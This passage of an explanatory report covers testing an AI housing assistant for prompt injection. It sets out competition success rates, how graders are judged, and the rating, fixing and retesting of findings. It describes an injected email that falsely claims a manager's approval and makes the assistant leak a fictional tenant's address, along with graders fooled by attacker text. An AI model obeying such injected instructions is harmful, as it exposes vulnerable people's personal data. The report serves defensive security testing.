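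Success rates for the same contest also vary widely. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%. The paper's table of averages lists 12.7% for all attacks together, and Gray Swan's own article on the contest gives rates between 1.47% and 6.49% for the models. These figures can't all use the same method of counting or averaging.

Gray Swan's next agent contest, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, tested only indirect injection. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more than general ability. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

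The paper treats its figures as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-step attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any separate filters. These conditions favoured attackers, but an expert's success rate could still be well above the average, because the average includes beginners' idle attempts and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Anthropic, whose model performed best, also proposed the competition and commented on its design, though random pseudonyms hid the models' identities from participants.

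Claude Opus 4.5 now has at least six different published figures, all of them for prompt injection.

| What the figure counts | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every attempt in the 2026 competition, by participants of all abilities | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Reruns of attacks that had already worked on at least one model | 2.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| One strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | The Decoder |
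| At least one success in ten attempts on that benchmark | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Competition scenarios in which anybody succeeded | 35.1% (13 of 37) | Dziemian and colleagues |
| At least one success in 100 attempts on that benchmark | 63% | The Decoder |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this model as 99.5% resistant even though an attack usually succeeds within 100 attempts. Before comparing two success rates, a buyer needs to know what counted as an attempt, who the attackers were, how many attempts they had and what they were trying to achieve.

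### Developers' own figures

Model developers have begun to publish similar numbers, and the latest are much better. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's pre-release tests, on 24 July. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results on a benchmark of indirect injections. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. For Muse Spark, the best model from any company other than Anthropic, the figure within 15 attempts was 16.5%.

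Schneier, a security expert, says nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The figures support his second point, but a council still shouldn't rely on the model alone. If 100 people each made 15 attempts, and each person had a 2.0% chance of succeeding within those 15, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 87%.

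An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, even over 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts with additional safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, and that safeguards cut this to 2.09%.

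The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against an Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic selected the scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of what such an agent meets. Even if they were, the upper bound on the rate of successful attacks would be 2.3%. The test also covered Anthropic's own software, so the result wouldn't carry over to an email assistant that a council had built around the same model. The result is still progress, and Birch should expect to work harder against a model like this than against one from 2025.

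### Deciding whether an attack worked

All these percentages depend on a person or program deciding which attempts succeeded. The simplest grader is a program that checks for a definite event. For the housing assistant, the council could give each invented neighbour a postcode that appears nowhere else, and Birch could search every outgoing email for those postcodes. This check is fast and consistent, but it would miss an answer such as "she's in the new flats behind the station", which would help a violent former partner almost as much as the postcode.

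Most large tests now use a language model as a grader because it can recognise an answer like that. In the 2026 competition, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether it concealed the attack. An attempt passed only if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues chose this threshold from experience of earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data. A different threshold could have produced somewhat different success rates.

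Text can mislead a language model used as a grader, just as it can mislead the model under test. An email that convinces the assistant it has permission to reveal an address might convince the grader too. The competition's organisers reduced this risk by removing the attacker's text from what the grader read. Birch could do the same by showing its grader only the assistant's replies and tool calls and a plain description of what counts as a leak.

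Automated attackers can also learn to score well without achieving anything. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, success was measured partly by how likely the target model was to produce a certain phrase. The attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times, since language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. The high score gave no information about the defence. The researchers checked their attacks by hand to make sure that none relied on a flaw in the scoring.

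Small grading error rates matter a great deal when real successes are rare. Suppose Birch runs an automated search that makes 10,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed. A grader that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes would report about 145 successes, about 100 of them false. The assistant would look about three times as vulnerable as it is, and the report would omit five real leaks.

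A person should therefore read every reported success, which in this example means 145 transcripts and perhaps a day's work. The five missed leaks are harder to find because they are scattered among nearly 10,000 apparent failures. Testers can read a random sample of these failures and look closely at near misses, such as attempts in which the model opened the neighbour's file but apparently didn't send anything.

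People make mistakes too. They get bored, skim long tool logs, and disagree about borderline cases such as the flats behind the station. If two testers grade the same 50 transcripts independently, the council will at least learn how often they disagree.

In the 2025 agent competition, an AI system judged attacks first, and participants could appeal to experts from the AI Security Institute. Nasr and colleagues also used human judges for appeals after finding cases where AgentDojo's automatic check had failed. Appeals help less than they seem to because they mostly correct wrongful rejections. Participants who want prize money have no reason to complain when a grader wrongly accepts their attack.

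Intertek's *Securing government innovation in the age of AI* describes how one testing company tested an AI application for an unnamed UK government department. Its testers simulated attacks with the company's own AI tools and examined the application's user interfaces, APIs and cloud configuration. They related their tests to OWASP's list for language-model applications. A language model graded the outputs against written criteria. It ran on local machines with no outside connection, so the department's data didn't go to an outside AI service.

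Much of this is sensible, and the test covered far more than the chat box. But the case study is an advertisement by the vendor, Intertek, and ends by promoting a subscription for continuous testing. Intertek says the exercise let the department deploy its application "with confidence", but doesn't report the number of attempts, the share that succeeded or how often people checked the grader's decisions. A department considering the same service should ask for all three figures.

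## How findings are rated, fixed and retested

After six days of testing, Birch has a long log of attacks, nearly all of which failed. Suppose the worst entry is an email Birch sent from a registered tenant's address, claiming that a housing manager had approved the request. The assistant replied with the new address of an invented neighbour. Birch then sent the same email another 200 times, clearing the assistant's memory each time, and got the address four times. Birch now has to report that result as a finding the council can act on, but most reporting rules assume that software behaves the same way each time.

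### What a report has to contain

The NCSC requires CHECK teams to confirm that each vulnerability exists whenever they can, and to rate it high, medium, low or informational. The rating combines the flaw's technical severity, the harm to this particular customer and any controls already in place. If the team lowers a severity rating, it has to explain why. The team must also give a solution for each finding, and an alternative in case the customer can't carry out the full solution within a reasonable time. The NCSC discourages blanket recommendations such as "sanitise all inputs".

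A CHECK report must not contain personal information. This makes a leak of personal information harder to document, because the best proof is the leaked text. Birch can print the whole exchange only because the neighbour in it is fictional.

CERT-In, the Indian agency, requires its auditors to give every finding a severity score and an estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit it, and to set repair deadlines according to severity. Auditors must also report critical and high-severity findings to the customer as they find them. The council should ask Birch to report serious findings this way too, because the council could then disconnect the case-file search the afternoon Birch finds a serious flaw in it, instead of waiting weeks for the report.

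An attack that works one time in fifty is hard to confirm by repeating it a few times. If a council officer sends Birch's email 20 times to check the finding, there is about a two-in-three chance that every attempt will fail, and the officer may conclude that Birch made a mistake. A single logged success is enough to confirm that the weakness exists. The report should also give the number of successes, four out of 200, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 5%.

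### Where CVSS and EPSS fit badly

CERT-In requires assessors to score severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0.0 to 10.0. CHECK teams may give a CVSS score alongside their own rating, but not in place of it. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attack works over the internet, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs first and whether a victim has to do anything. Other questions cover the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and of others connected to it. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

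Birch's email works over the internet, requires only a registered tenant's address, and exposes data without altering or disabling anything. That combination scores 7.1 in CVSS 4.0. The score rises to 8.7 if the assessor decides that a tenant's email address doesn't count as prior access, and drops from 7.1 to medium if the assessor treats the trial and error as high complexity. CVSS has no field for a success rate, so a leak that happens one time in fifty can score the same as one that happens every time.

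The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will exploit a software vulnerability. It helps an organisation with hundreds of known flaws decide which to patch first. But it only covers flaws with an entry in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities. EchoLeak has an entry because it affected a product with many customers. The over-broad search in the housing assistant exists only at this council, so it is unlikely to get one.

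CERT-In nevertheless requires a CVE number for every finding, along with a reference to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of general types of weakness. The reference is easy to provide because the list includes missing access checks. An auditor would have to write "not applicable" for the CVE number and the EPSS score. The council should therefore avoid sorting its findings by EPSS score, or the leak of tenants' addresses could end up below an outdated web library that has a CVE entry.

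### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has proposed a score for agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The project released version 0.8 in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the agent's total score on ten characteristics, including acting without human approval, powerful tools, lasting memory and unpredictable behaviour. Each is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1.00 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong.

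The housing assistant might score 5.5 for F, with the maximum for acting alone, taking instructions in ordinary language, unpredictability and memory. T is 0.97 because Birch has demonstrated the attack. The finding's score would rise from 7.1 to 8.6, or to 7.2 if Birch counted the existing filter as partial protection.

The idea behind the score is sound, because a flaw can do more damage in an agent that can act on it. In one of OWASP's examples, the score for a prompt injection that gradually makes an online assistant give inaccurate answers rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP says that after a jump like this, the owner should restrict what the agent can do instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw.

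OWASP says the scores only rank findings, so averages and score differences within a severity band are not meaningful. It also treats the value of 0.67 for strong protections as provisional until organisations report how well their protections work.

The example that reached 7.1 gets a full mark for self-modification because the agent's goals drift, but under OWASP's own rubric an agent that can change only its prompts or settings gets half a mark. With half a mark, the example scores 6.7 and drops from high to medium. All ten of OWASP's worked examples end up high or critical, although their CVSS scores range from low to critical. This is partly because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed no protection, but a council with ten such ratings would still struggle to decide what to fix first. With strong protections, however, even a 10 falls to 6.7, which is medium.

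The formula also leaves out the measured success rate. Because unpredictability adds to the score, an assistant that leaks occasionally can score higher than one that leaks every time. The housing assistant scores zero for changing identity because it always uses the same account, even though that account's access to every tenancy makes the attack dangerous. OWASP is working on a complementary method that uses decision trees instead of arithmetic, which may suit findings like this better.

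### One finding, rated in full

For now, the council would learn more from CHECK's simple scale if Birch showed its reasoning.

| Part of the rating | Birch's finding |
| --- | --- |
| Success rate | 4 of 200 attempts on the copy; 1 of 50 on the live system, using invented tenants |
| Attacker's access | A registered tenant's email address; no password and no sight of the system prompt |
| Consequence | The attacker receives another tenant's new address; the search covers every tenancy |
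| Existing controls | A filter, which the email passed; logs of every search, which nobody reads until the following week |
| CVSS | 7.1 |
| Rating | High |

The email fails 98% of the time, but someone who sent it 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the address, and a violent former partner would have reason to keep trying. The digital team might argue for a medium rating because of the high failure rate, and its argument would be stronger if the council blocked a sender after the first attempt to open someone else's file. Birch could then reasonably lower the rating, but would have to say in the report that the lower rating depended on that block.

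### Three possible remedies

| Remedy | Effect on this attack | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A better filter for injected instructions | Probably catches this email and similar ones | Emails with new wording; the search still covers every tenancy |
| A search limited to the sender's own tenancy | Blocks the neighbour's file whatever the email says | Anything in the sender's own file; false bookings; emails from a tenant's hijacked account |
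| An officer's approval for every reply | Gives a person the chance to stop the leak | Mistakes by tired officers; bookings made before anyone sees the reply |

A filter is the quickest fix to install and the weakest. David C of the NCSC warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and recommends suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk.

Limiting the search is the best remedy, but it is incomplete. Suppose a woman has left a joint tenancy to escape her partner, and an officer has noted her new address in the old tenancy's file. Her partner is still a tenant there, so the limited search would still give him access to that file. The council would also need to move such addresses to a record the assistant can't access.

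Officers would need five hours a day to approve 300 replies at one minute each. The council could hold back only replies that contain an address, but software looking for addresses would miss a description of where the building is.

If the supplier of the case-file software needed three months to limit the search, Birch would have to suggest a temporary measure. The safest is to disconnect the search and have officers answer questions about case files while the assistant continues to book repairs.

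Birch should also report the over-broad search and the model's susceptibility to injection as separate findings. The council can close the first but not the second, because injection has no complete fix. The second finding's rating can still fall once a manipulated model has less access. If Birch combined them, the council would have a high-risk finding that stayed open forever, and staff would learn to ignore it.

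### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under CERT-In's guidelines, the head of the audited organisation must authorise any decision to retain, avoid, transfer or reduce a reported risk. At the council, that would be the chief executive. Birch can't accept a risk on the council's behalf, and the CHECK standard doesn't specify who should, so a British council has to decide for itself. It should choose someone who has the authority to switch the assistant off and isn't on the digital team that built it.

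David C wants the people who own the risk to know that some of it will remain, but a general warning isn't enough for a decision. After the council limits the search, Birch's report might say:

"An email can still make the assistant book an unnecessary repair or mislead the sender, as happened in 12 of 200 attempts. We found no way to get another tenant's file by email, but this result depends on the search rule, which two members of the digital team can change. We did not test text messages."

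If the council can't tolerate the remaining risk, officers will have to take over all bookings, and the chief executive needs to know what that would cost. Tenants would suffer most of the harm but have no part in the decision, so any acceptance of the risk should at least have an end date and lapse if the assistant gains a new tool or data source.

### How long a result holds

CERT-In discourages developers from changing an application's code after an audit. It also wants the certificate to show version numbers, timestamps and hash values. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Almost any change to the file changes the hash, so a customer can check whether the code is still what the auditors tested.

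This check could give false reassurance about the housing assistant. The supplier might replace the model, or the digital team might edit the system prompt in the supplier's online console, without changing the hash of the council's own code. Birch should also record the model's exact version, a hash of the system prompt, each tool's permissions, the filter's settings and every source of text. The council can't freeze the case files, which change daily, but it can record who can add to them.

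Each of these changes can invalidate a good test result. A new model may follow instructions in an email that the old one ignored. An edit to the prompt may remove a sentence that made the model more cautious. A new tool gives a manipulated model something else to misuse, and a new data source lets more people send text to the model.

CERT-In requires an audit before any major change, including a settings change that affects sensitive data, but not before a minor one. A one-sentence edit to the prompt may look minor to the person making it. The council should classify changes by what they could affect, so any edit to the instructions about case files would be major. The UK government's voluntary AI code similarly advises developers to test a major update as if it were a new version.

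Good records also protect the testers. CERT-In can suspend an auditor if problems appear soon after an audit, which would be unfair if the supplier had changed the model since.

CERT-In's minimum of one test a year is easy to budget for. But if the supplier updates the model every two months, the council could spend most of the year relying on a test of an older version. Testing after each major change solves this only if someone notices the change. Testing only after changes would also miss new attack methods, which can make an unchanged assistant less safe, so CERT-In wants periodic audits even when nothing major has changed.

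Continuous automated testing can catch sudden changes quickly. A program could send Birch's saved attacks to the copy every night and alert the council if one worked. It would have to try each attack repeatedly every night, because one that works one time in fifty would take 50 nights on average to show up at one try a night. The program would also find little that Birch hadn't already thought of.

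The council needs both automated and expert testing. It can run the saved attacks every night and bring experts back for a day or two before a new model, tool or data source goes live, and for a full test once a year. CERT-In recommends contracts of two to three years for critical applications, which would let the same testers build on what they know. The council should still bring in different people occasionally, since a team that has missed something may miss it again.

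### What a retest has to repeat

CERT-In expects a follow-up audit after the repairs. The auditors issue their final report only once they have checked the live application. If they tested only a copy, they must state this in the report. A finding that is still open at the next audit counts as a repeat.

Suppose the council chose the filter, and Birch retested it by sending the original email 20 times. Even if nobody had fixed anything, there would be about a two-in-three chance that all 20 attempts would fail. Birch would need 149 failures in a row to say, at the usual 95% level, that the success rate was now below 2%. That result would apply only to one email, so the testers would also have to write new versions designed to get past the filter. Before retesting, they should send the original email to the unrepaired version until it works at least once, to check that no other change has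 stopped the attack.

The limited search is much easier to retest because it doesn't depend on the model. Birch can call the search directly as one invented tenant and ask for another's file, then try a former tenant, a joint tenant and an address with no tenancy. Birch should also read the rule and send a few emails through each channel in case one of them uses a different search.

If the council relies on officers to approve replies, the retest has to include them. Birch could mix 20 replies containing an invented neighbour's address into a normal week's work and count how many the officers approve. CERT-In's rules for testing staff are sensible here, since they require anonymous or statistical results and don't allow anyone to be penalised.

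Whatever the fix, Birch should also send some ordinary requests about boilers and damp, because a search that refused everyone would pass every security check. The digital team would then soon come under pressure to remove the limit.
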